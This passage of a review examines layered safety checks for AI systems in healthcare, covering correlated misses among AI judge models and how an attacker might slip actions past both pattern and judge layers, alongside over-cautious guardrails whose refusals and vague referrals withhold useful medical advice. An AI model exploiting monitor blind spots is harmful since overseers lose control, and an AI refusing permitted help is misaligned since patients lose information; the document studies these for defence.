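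The sandbox gave accurate information about the next step, but Qwen and GLM were no safer with it than with ordinary forecasts. Knowing the immediate result of each action doesn't prevent harm that builds up over several actions, and the sandbox could detect only the violations that its checks covered. For Gemini, however, sandbox results raised safety by 10.2 points over ordinary forecasts and slightly increased completion. Gemini also did worse on both measures when the researchers removed or damaged the explanations, so it seems to have used the accurate information.

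### Whether prediction causes the gain

Besides forecasting, a gate checks each action against the rules a second time, makes the agent reconsider, and uses several times as much computation. When the world model predicts only one step ahead, its forecast may be little more than ordinary policy enforcement. Zhao and colleagues found that the whole system improved safety on office tasks, but their results don't show how much of the improvement came from predicting consequences.

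Two further comparisons would help settle this. One is with a gate that rejects the same share of actions at random, to measure the effect of making the agent try again. The other is with a gate that applies the same rules to each action as it stands, using the same amount of computation but no forecast. If the predictive gate did no better than this second gate, its forecasts would be adding nothing.

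The best evidence that prediction helps is that Vanguard made more errors without forecasts and Gemini improved with sandbox results. Both findings suggest that a system can make better decisions when it has better information about consequences. They don't show that current world models provide this information reliably, particularly several steps ahead.

A clinic could test some of its agent's actions in a sandbox, for example by changing an appointment on a copy of the calendar. It can't test medical advice this way, because the outcome depends on what the patient does after reading it. The researchers ran all these agent tests on benchmarks, mostly in simulated settings, and none measured harm to patients.

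## How the layers work together

No single check would be enough to protect the clinic's patients, so the usual advice is to run several. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes this as a ubiquitous principle in safety engineering, also known as the Swiss cheese model. Each check has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, but a problem gets through only if every check misses it.

The argument for layers runs as follows:

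1. Each layer misses some harmful cases.
2. Different layers miss different cases.
3. Therefore few harmful cases get past all the layers.

Every test of a guardrail shows that it misses some harmful cases, so the argument for using several layers depends on whether they miss different ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if the layers' errors are independent, the share of harmful cases that gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10 percent would then miss 1 percent together. If they fail on exactly the same cases, they still miss 10 percent together, and the second layer adds cost without catching anything the first one missed.

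Most real pairs fall somewhere between. For two layers that check the same material,

joint miss rate = m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> + φ × √(m<sub>1</sub>(1 − m<sub>1</sub>) × m<sub>2</sub>(1 − m<sub>2</sub>)),

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the layers' miss rates and φ is the correlation between their misses. With two 10 percent layers this becomes 0.01 + 0.09φ. A correlation of only 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 3.7 percent, almost four times what independence would give.

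### Whether layers miss different cases

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this on 1,119 actions that an agent might attempt, 560 of which a safe system should block. One layer was a set of 174 text patterns. The others were language models acting as judges, three of them Anthropic's Claude models and the fourth OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table gives the share of the 560 dangerous actions that two pairs of layers missed.

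| Pair | First layer alone | Second layer alone | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and Claude Opus | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns and the judge were close to independent, but the two judges together missed almost five times as many actions as they would have if their errors were independent. By Yang's measure, the two judges were worth about 1.3 independent layers.

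Using a second judge from another company helped little. When Yang added a DeepSeek judge, its misses overlapped with the OpenAI and Anthropic judges' misses about as much as the Anthropic judges' misses overlapped with one another. Larger panels also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so upgrading every judge could make their errors more alike.

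Some of the overlap arises because certain cases are hard for any judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty accounts for 32 to 62 percent of the excess joint misses, depending on the measure used, but could not establish what causes the rest.

A layer that fails independently of the others can still miss many dangerous actions. The text patterns missed 53 percent of those in a set about cloud computing, which they were not written to cover. A layer's accuracy when used alone is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Yang added a set of cloud rules that cut the patterns' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, counting referrals to a person as misses, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Adding the original patterns to three judges caught between 1.5 and 4 times as many further cases as adding a fourth judge, depending on how Yang counted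 referrals.

These results come from actions that nobody designed to defeat the layers, whereas an attacker would search for an action that gets past both patterns and judges. Yang found no correlation between the misses of patterns and judges but could not prove independence, because only seven actions got past both layers of the pair in the table. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the misses of patterns and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

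In the clinic example, if one guard model misses "most people your age do well on 5 mg", a second guard model reading the same draft is likely to miss it too. A check that the leaflet supports the draft works differently, so it would probably be a better second layer. Multiplying two layers' miss rates also makes sense only if both layers cover the same harm. It would be meaningless for the guard model and a permission check on the prescription record, because only the guard model checks the advice in messages.

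### How false blocks add up

If any layer can block a request, a harmless request gets through only when every layer passes it. Three independent layers that each wrongly block 3 percent of permitted requests together block 1 − 0.97<sup>3</sup>, or about 8.7 percent. Ten such layers would block 26 percent. If all three layers wrongly block the same requests, however, the total stays at 3 percent. Layers that make similar judgments therefore add little protection, but they also add fewer false blocks than independent layers would.

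Adding up the false-refusal rates of individual layers can underestimate the rate for the whole stack, because layers may interact. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured a false-refusal rate of 83 percent for an assembled stack, compared with the 60 percent predicted from its individual layers.

An operator can reduce false blocks by requiring several layers to agree before the system blocks anything. In the next table, three independent layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests and wrongly block 3 percent of harmless ones. The last column shows the weighted total of errors for a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. It uses the earlier weights for the clinic, 1 for a false block and 50 for a miss.

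| The system blocks if | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any layer fires | 0.1% | 8.7% | 87,290 |
| At least two fire | 2.8% | 0.26% | 4,043 |
| All three fire | 27.1% | 0.003% | 13,577 |
| There is no guardrail | 100% | 0% | 50,000 |

Under these assumptions, letting any layer block on its own is worse than having no guardrail, and requiring two to agree is far better than either. The gain would be smaller with real layers, whose errors overlap. The best rule also depends on the harm. Where one miss could kill someone, the clinic may reasonably let any layer block and work on making the blocks less disruptive.

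### What to do when a check fires

The harm a block does depends largely on the fallback. Refusal is the simplest fallback, and it suits requests with no safe answer, such as how to poison someone without detection. But a stock refusal can also remove useful help, as Llama Guard did in the MedHarm tests. If the clinic streams answers to the screen, a refusal may cut one off partway. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the company's service sends segments of a streamed answer as the model completes them and stops when the filter detects a violation. The patient may see only half an instruction about a dose, so the clinic's software should remove the fragment or explain it.

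Rewriting an answer can keep the useful part. Guardrails AI's toolkit can correct an output with ordinary code, check it again, and call the model again only if the correction fails. The default in OpenAI's *Quickstart* is to block a forbidden tool call and let the agent continue so that it can explain the problem to the user. A developer can choose to halt the run instead.

Each rewrite also gives the checker another chance to pass a bad answer. If a checker misses 10 percent of bad answers and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four bad drafts passes is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or 34 percent. Limiting revisions therefore reduces misses as well as delay.

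Asking a question works best when the system lacks a fact. Before answering a question about ibuprofen, the assistant can ask whether the patient has kidney disease. This takes the patient a few seconds and may avoid a refusal. However, patients may not know, and someone who wants a dangerous answer can lie.

Human reviewers can resolve cases that software can't, provided that someone is available. In Yang's study, the GPT-5.5 judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for human review. If a reviewer stops all 47, 1.4 percent of the dangerous actions are missed, compared with 9.8 percent if nobody stops them. The clinic would need to know which figure applies overnight. Reviewers also need enough time to assess each case. If 8.7 percent of harmless messages were referred, every 1,000 would produce 87 unnecessary referrals, and clinicians tend to override alerts when they get too many.

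### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, time out or lose its network connection. A system *fails open* if it then lets the request continue and *fails closed* if it stops the request. Products differ in their defaults, so an operator has to look them up.

Microsoft's content filter fails open, like OpenAI's guardrails library in its default mode. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns the usual success code. The developer's software has to look for a separate error message to find out that the filter didn't run. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes software that connects applications to Amazon's guardrail service. By default, this software rejects a request if it gets no verdict within five seconds, but an operator can make it fail open. It passes streamed answers through unchecked, even when it is set to reject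 requests after a failed check.

Whether to fail open or closed depends on what the system is about to do. Cisco's *Fail modes* recommends failing open on a developer's laptop and failing closed in strict production systems. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) applies the same idea to individual actions. If a safety check times out, the system blocks a high-risk action and opens a priority case for review. It may allow a lower-risk action, but must log and escalate it. Repeated failures switch the whole deployment to a reduced mode.

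Blocking every action can also be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions whenever its check fails but still allows a short list of approved emergency actions, including stopping, releasing a dangerous grip and asking a person for help. The clinic's equivalent would be a fixed message with the emergency number, which the software can display even if the model and every guard are down. During an outage, the clinic might also let patients read approved leaflets while blocking changes to their records.

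*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes *fault tolerance*, where a spare component takes over, from *fail-safe* behaviour, where the system withdraws permission to continue because it can no longer guarantee protection. A clinic could use both by keeping a second copy of its guard model and setting a rule for what happens when both copies fail. A spare is useful only if it doesn't depend on the same power supply, network or provider; otherwise one outage disables both.

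A fallback model can also hide the failure. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) therefore omits one from its design for a chemical plant. If a connection fails, the software ends the control loop and records the failure. This is easier to audit than a system that switches to a weaker checker without alerting anyone, but it makes the service less available.

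### CareGuardAI and a question about aspirin

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, combine several layers in a system that answers patients' questions. In their main example, a patient writes: "I am 6 months pregnant; can I take aspirin?" The system handles the message in five steps:

1. **Triage.** A small language model, Phi-3.5, sorts the question into one of six risk categories, such as a request for a prescription. Keyword rules and the model also look for signs that the patient is vulnerable, and here they find the pregnancy.
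2. **Screening questions.** If important facts are missing, the system asks multiple-choice questions about matters such as pregnancy, the severity of symptoms and medical history. It skips questions that the message has already answered.
3. **A constrained answer.** Fixed rules turn the category and the patient's circumstances into instructions. For this patient, the instruction is not to prescribe. GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer under that instruction.
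4. **Two risk scores.** Two copies of another small model, Llama 3.1, grade the answer from 1 to 5. One grades the clinical danger. The other grades the risk of *hallucination*, meaning false or unsupported claims, and uses the worse of its grades for facts and for reasoning.
5. **Release or revision.** The system releases the answer only if both scores are at most 2. Otherwise it returns the scorers' criticisms to GPT-4o-mini for up to three revisions.

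The paper is inconsistent about what happens after a third failed revision. In the text, the system blocks the answer and refers the patient to a professional. The algorithm instead returns the last draft, which neither scorer has graded, and sends it to a fallback procedure.

The aspirin answer passed on the first attempt. It advises the patient to consult an obstetrician or midwife, and adds that doctors sometimes use aspirin in specific circumstances but it can pose risks to mother and baby.

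On 466 difficult questions from the PatientSafeBench benchmark, triage alone cut the share of answers with safety violations from 19.7 to 2.8 percent. Violations on requests for prescriptions fell from 57.7 to 11.3 percent, and overconfident diagnoses disappeared. These figures cover only the first layer and the instructions it produces, before either scorer runs.

The next table compares the full system with GPT-4o-mini alone on three benchmarks. An answer counts as acceptable if both risk scores are at most 2.

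| Benchmark | Questions | Acceptable: GPT-4o-mini | Acceptable: CareGuardAI | Blocked by CareGuardAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatientSafeBench | 466 | 84.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| MedSafetyBench | 450 | 86.7% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| MedHallu | 200 | 60.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

At most 1.1 percent of questions on any benchmark needed a revision. The average delay was 13.8 seconds per question.

### How far to trust those results

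The main weakness is that CareGuardAI's own scorers define success. The system releases an answer only if both scores are at most 2, and the researchers use the same rule to count it as acceptable. If the scorers wrongly approved a dangerous answer, it would still count as acceptable.

The paper's other figures suggest this may have happened. With triage alone, about 13 of the 466 PatientSafeBench answers contained violations. In the full test on the same questions, the system blocked six answers and revised one. If the drafts were similar in both tests, the scorers stopped at most seven of the 13 violations and the system released the rest as safe. GPT-4o-mini's answers vary from run to run, so this is a rough estimate.

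The hallucination scorer is also weak. Nasarian and colleagues tested it on true and false medical answers and found an *AUROC* of 0.77. This is the chance that the scorer gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect scorer 1. The scorer detected crude inventions well but was less sensitive to plausible errors, which patients are also less likely to notice. A low hallucination score on 99.5 percent of MedHallu answers therefore doesn't mean that 99.5 percent were accurate.

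The clinical scores contain little information either. They averaged between 2.00 and 2.02 on all three benchmarks, and almost no answer scored above 2, so nearly every answer must have scored exactly 2. If a clinic lowered the threshold to 1 to be stricter, it would block almost everything.

Nasarian and colleagues also used the 200 MedHallu questions for an *ablation*, a test that removes one component at a time. The table gives percentages of answers.

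| Version | Acceptable on both scores | Clinical risk 3 or more | Hallucination risk 3 or more | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without triage | 39.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| Without the hallucination scorer | 58.0 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 18.5 |
| Without the clinical scorer | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 60.5 |
| Full system | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper concludes that the system needs all its parts, but the versions it compares don't seem comparable. The version without triage made no revisions, although 61 percent of its answers exceeded the thresholds, so it had apparently lost the revision step as well. It also did worse than GPT-4o-mini with no guardrails, which had 60 percent acceptable answers, even though adding two scorers can't make a model's first draft worse.

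The revision rates are even harder to explain. Without the clinical scorer, the system revised 60.5 percent of answers based on their hallucination scores alone. The full system uses the same hallucination scorer and can also revise answers based on their clinical scores, so it should have revised at least as many, but it revised only 0.5 percent. Something else must have differed between the runs, so the ablation can't show how much each component contributes.

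The aspirin example shows a drawback of this caution. Without guardrails, GPT-4o-mini also advised the patient to consult her healthcare provider. It added that doctors may recommend low-dose aspirin for women at risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure, and that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable. Nasarian and colleagues give this answer a clinical risk of 4 because, they say, it prescribes medication. But it doesn't tell the patient to take anything, and it broadly agrees with the guidelines they cite, which recommend aspirin for pregnant patients with particular risk factors, such as diabetes or earlier preeclampsia.

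The guarded answer leaves out why doctors prescribe low-dose aspirin and how the doses differ. A patient whose doctor has prescribed it might read the vague warning and stop taking it. Another patient at risk of preeclampsia would not learn that aspirin might help her. The screening step could have asked whether a doctor had recommended aspirin, and at what dose, but in the example the system already had the fact that triggered its rule and asked nothing more.

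Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge that the system may refer patients to healthcare providers for low-risk questions. In one example, the system replaces an invented statistic about vitamin D with the advice that the need for supplements depends on individual factors and that it is best to consult a provider. The revision removes a false claim but tells the patient very little.

### Speed against coverage

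Patients may accept a 13.8-second wait for an answer about aspirin, but not for every message about an appointment. Even with fast checks, the delay adds up when an agent takes many steps. Microsoft estimates that each enforcement point on its platform adds 50 to 100 milliseconds. An agent that makes 20 tool calls, with a check before and after each, would spend two to four seconds on checks.

In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) reduce the delay by running a small classifier on the same server as the clinical assistant and sending only some messages to a larger model in the cloud. They tested this with a fictional healthcare company's rules, which bar the assistant from revealing patients' identities, diagnosing or prescribing, writing above a fifth-grade reading level, or endorsing criticism of the clinic. Half of the 1,000 test texts broke one of these rules.

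On average, the local classifier took 39 milliseconds per text and the larger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, took 569. The delays in the table for the two combined systems are estimates based on those averages.

| Arrangement | Violations missed, of 500 | Harmless texts blocked, of 500 | Sent to the larger model | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local classifier alone | 9 | 2 | 0% | 39 ms |
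| Larger model alone | 7 | 1 | 100% | 569 ms |
| Larger model reviews everything the classifier flags | 16 | 0 | 49.3% | about 320 ms |
| Larger model reviews only uncertain texts | 3 | 0 | 1.9% | about 50 ms |

When the larger model reviewed every text the classifier flagged, the system missed more violations than either model did alone. It blocked a text only if both models flagged it, so a miss by either one let the violation through. The classifier missed nine violations, which never reached the larger model, and the larger model cleared seven others that the classifier had flagged, for a total of 16 misses.

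The last arrangement uses two thresholds. The classifier passes a text if it estimates the probability of a violation at below 20 percent, blocks it at 80 percent or above, and sends anything in between to the larger model. The larger model therefore cannot overrule the classifier's confident decisions. A wider band, from 5 to 95 percent, sent more texts to the larger model (6.2 percent) but missed six violations instead of three.

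Broyde and Joshi emphasise that the two models never made a mistake on the same text, but this is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. The classifier made 11 errors and the larger model made eight, so if their errors were independent, we would expect about 0.09 shared errors in 1,000 texts. Finding none is therefore unsurprising, and the sample is too small to rule out a mild correlation.

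The fast classifier covers a narrow set of rules. Training it on examples of these four rules raised its accuracy from about 87 percent to 98.9 percent. If the clinic adds a rule, it will probably have to train the classifier on new examples, whereas it can add the rule to the larger model's prompt. The classifier was slightly better than the larger model at detecting diagnoses and prescriptions, but it missed seven of the 150 texts that were too hard to read, while the larger model missed two. An operator could therefore send uncertain cases to the larger model only for the rules on which the classifier is weak.

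Some checks don't need a language model. In a separate test of detecting identifying details in medical queries, simple text patterns were right 98.5 percent of the time and took 0.05 milliseconds, while Gemini was right 99.6 percent of the time and took about a second. Names in real messages may be less regular than those in the benchmark, but running the patterns first adds almost no delay.

The results come from texts that a language model wrote, and each violating text broke only one rule. Clinicians did not review the full set, and Broyde and Joshi did not measure delays in live use. Real traffic would contain far fewer violations, which should reduce the load on the larger model because the two-threshold system sent it only 0.6 percent of harmless texts.

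A similar arrangement might make CareGuardAI faster, since its scorers rarely changed an answer. The clinic could run them only when a fast classifier gave an uncertain result. The clinic would have to train that classifier on clinicians' judgements, because CareGuardAI's own scores were almost all 2 and vary too little to show which answers need further checking.

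## Evidence from healthcare

Most of the medical results so far, including those from MedHarm, SaFE-Scale and CareGuardAI, come from benchmarks, as is typical of the field. Ferreira and Rosa (2026), in *Large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 78 studies published up to April 2026. Only nine tested a language model in real clinical use, and only six were controlled trials. A clinic can therefore look up how often a guard model catches questions about poisoning, but it will struggle to find out whether using one improves patient outcomes.

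A few studies have examined whole systems or the advice that patients and clinicians would receive from them. The table lists their designs roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large randomised trial that follows patients | Whether the system changes common outcomes | Rare harms |
| Large comparison in which experts rate clinical notes | Whether the recorded care improves | Whether patients get better |
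| Small randomised trial | Whether people can use the system without frequent problems | Rare harms and modest benefits |
| Audit of real visits with no comparison group | How often advice is harmful, and what clinicians do with it | What would have happened without the system |
| Benchmark built from real cases | How often advice could cause harm if someone followed it | Whether anyone would follow it |
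| Scripted test of a product | Whether the product fails in particular situations | How often those situations arise |

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors but diagnose and prescribe independently. Its AI Consult tool looks for mistakes in an officer's notes during the visit:

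1. When the officer completes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o.
2. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can choose to read. Red means a safety-critical concern, and the officer has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.
3. The officer decides what to do. If the notes change, the software checks them again.

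Here a model checks a person, which reverses the usual arrangement. Its pop-up interrupts the officer but cannot stop a prescription. The model's advice can also be wrong, and then the officer is the only safeguard.

The strongest evidence comes from Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed the patients for 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent).

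After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI Consult. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585.

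The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. It was even less able to detect differences in the worst outcomes. There were six deaths and 27 hospitalisations, none of which independent reviewers attributed to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Results from an earlier study at Penda, funded by OpenAI, looked more favourable. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had AI Consult with colleagues who did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool. With AI Consult, diagnostic errors were 16 percent less common and treatment errors 13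 percent less common. The published figures imply that treatment errors still occurred in about 49 percent of visits with the tool, compared with about 57 percent without it.

Some of this improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and the physicians could judge only what the officers had written. Pairs of physicians also agreed on whether a visit contained an error only slightly more often than chance would predict. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 percent of those in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients gave no answer.

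In the trial, too, experts rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when officers had AI Consult, but patients' outcomes did not clearly change. Together, the studies suggest that AI Consult improves recorded care and has at most a modest effect on short-term health. Models newer than GPT-4o may give better warnings, but officers would still have to act on them.

### Woebot and the problem of rare harm

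Woebot is a mental health chatbot that leads people through self-help exercises. Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who worked for Woebot's developer, tested a version that used a language model (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 2025). In autumn 2023 they randomly assigned 160 adults to use either this version (81 people) or an older, rule-based one (79 people) for two weeks.

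The generative version combined instructions to the model with several guardrails:

- A classifier looked for signs that a user intended to harm themselves or someone else, or had recently done so. If it found any, the message never reached the language model and the app offered a list of helplines.
- A second classifier detected messages that were off topic, including attempts to override the model's instructions, and the app steered the user back to the exercise.
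- The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
- Microsoft's content filter screened both the prompt and the model's reply.
- Ordinary code checked the reply's format and searched it for banned words.

After the trial, the study team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules. Four were undesirable but permitted. Three of these were in Spanish, after a user had written in Spanish, and the fourth told a hungover user that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". There were no serious adverse events.

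What the guardrails caught is much less clear. The classifier for dangerous messages flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people using the generative version and 13 of the 78 using the older one. (The table reporting this lists two people with two detections each, but the percentage beside them matches five people, so one of the figures is wrong.) Campellone and colleagues do not report how many of these flags were correct, how many dangerous messages the classifier missed, or how many replies the output checks blocked. The clean record could be due to good guardrails, or to a model that rarely produced unsafe replies while leading a narrow set of exercises. The researchers suggest a future study that removes the layers to measure what each contributes.

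The trial was also far too small to measure rare harm. Suppose the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000 over two weeks. The chance of seeing no such case among 81 users would be 0.999<sup>81</sup>, or about 92 percent. More generally, if a study of n people records no harm, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95 percent level satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

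For 81 users, p is about 3.7 percent. A study would need about 30,000 users and no cases to show that serious harm affected fewer than one user in 10,000. The 2,207 replies set a tighter limit on how often the model broke its rules, about one reply in 740. But that calculation treats the replies as independent, and they came from conversations with only 81 people.

Those people were also at lower risk than many who might use such an app. The trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year.

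### Advice that is missing

The Woebot reviewers looked for things the model should not have written, but a medical answer can also be dangerous because of what it omits. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, NOHARM, that counts both kinds of error.

The benchmark contains 100 cases adapted from written questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each case also has ten variants, with changes that should not affect the advice. A panel of 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, assessed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

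- An action rated 7 to 9 belongs in the answer, and leaving it out is an *error of omission*.
- An action rated 1 to 3 does not belong in the answer, and recommending it is an *error of commission*.
- An action rated 4 to 6 is uncertain and counts as neither.

Ratings further from 5 mean more serious potential harm. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

The main comparison in the latest version of the paper covers 20 language models and four medical tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9 and 24.6 percent of cases contained a potentially severe error. Omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. The retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, and every system did worse on the variants.

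Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical system that never recommends anything. It made a potentially severe error in 37 percent of cases. Because it omits every step, these are the cases that contained at least one vital step. If four fifths of the worst model's severe errors were omissions, that model left out a vital step in roughly half of those cases.

These rates come from a language model's grading of the answers, not from actual injuries. The model often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the doctor who asked the question might provide anyway. A patient who asks a chatbot directly may have nobody to provide what the answer leaves out.

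An output filter cannot easily fill this gap either. Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant how to take a new antibiotic. The answer gives the right dose and times but does not say to get urgent help if the face swells. Every sentence is true, permitted and supported by the leaflet, so a guard that searches for forbidden content would not flag the answer.

A filter looks for forbidden advice in an answer. A check for omissions looks for advice that the particular patient needs but the answer leaves out, so it must first work out what that patient needs, which is most of the work of answering the question.

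When an answer omits something, the system has to add it or ask the model to revise, because blocking the answer would also withhold the rest of the advice. A strict check could produce long answers that bury the important warning, because a reviewer can nearly always think of something more to add.

For common questions, the clinic can write the list itself. Ordinary code could attach the warning about swelling to every answer about starting an antibiotic. The clinic could also ask the model to be thorough, but in NOHARM, prompts that encouraged completeness improved only the general models. They made the medical retrieval tools worse, perhaps because those tools already had carefully written instructions.

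A second model can help with less predictable questions. Wu and colleagues tested models that reviewed their own answers, revised another model's answer, or merged several independent answers. Unlike a filter, these reviewers could add missing steps. The gains depended on a strong model doing the final review, and a poorly chosen combination could make the answer worse. Models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when reviewing a different model's work than when reviewing their own. This modest gain is consistent with Yang's finding that judges from different companies share many of their errors.

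### ChatGPT Health's triage and crisis messages

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions, including how urgently someone should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. The system had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

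In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This widely reported figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each was presented with and without examination and test results, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The system made no such errors in 128 other responses about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the aorta. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but underestimated conditions that were still getting worse.

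The test's format may also have affected the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of each of the 60 cases. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
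| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which the graders matched to the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if a particular sign was present. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, the effect was reversed. Three models chose emergency care in 0 to 24 percent of runs when they had to pick a letter, but always recommended it in their own words.

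The 52 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it is safe.

More important for guardrails, a banner linking to the American suicide and crisis lifeline appeared inconsistently. In one case, a 27-year-old reported having thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner, headed "Help is available", appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal test results, although the danger was the same.

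Ramaswamy and colleagues then extended the test to 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for only four, and never in the 160 responses to the other ten. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. The criticism of the answer format is weaker here, because the two versions of the pills case used the same format and differed only in the patient's test results.

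The researchers could observe whether the banner appeared but not what triggered it. A classifier may have assessed the whole message at once, so that the normal results diluted the warning signs. If so, checking the patient's own words separately might help. An operator can easily test for this weakness by adding irrelevant text to messages that should trigger a crisis check.

Chatbots other than ChatGPT Health also make triage errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

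A confidence threshold might not catch such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric cases and recorded 23 responses that rated an emergency as less urgent. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, and in about 96 percent of their ratings overall.

### Human review as a safeguard

A clinic could have a clinician review the model's advice before anyone acts on it, as in the first version of AI Consult. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes how the clinician pressed a button, chose one of four prompts and received advice on the notes. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians audit 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool.

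The physicians judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, or 7.8 percent. Clinicians' final notes fully or partly reflected that advice in 67 of those visits, or 58 percent. The clinicians' own first notes contained a safety concern in 547 visits, but the model's advice led them to reduce or remove the risk in only 118 of these, or 22 percent. Follow-up reviews found that none of the potentially harmful advice had led to a bad outcome for a patient.

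Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that the model had often endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who left such a mistake alone would appear to have followed the model, whereas helpful advice counted as followed only if the clinician changed something. The audit is still worrying, because a reviewer who shares the model's mistake will not correct it.

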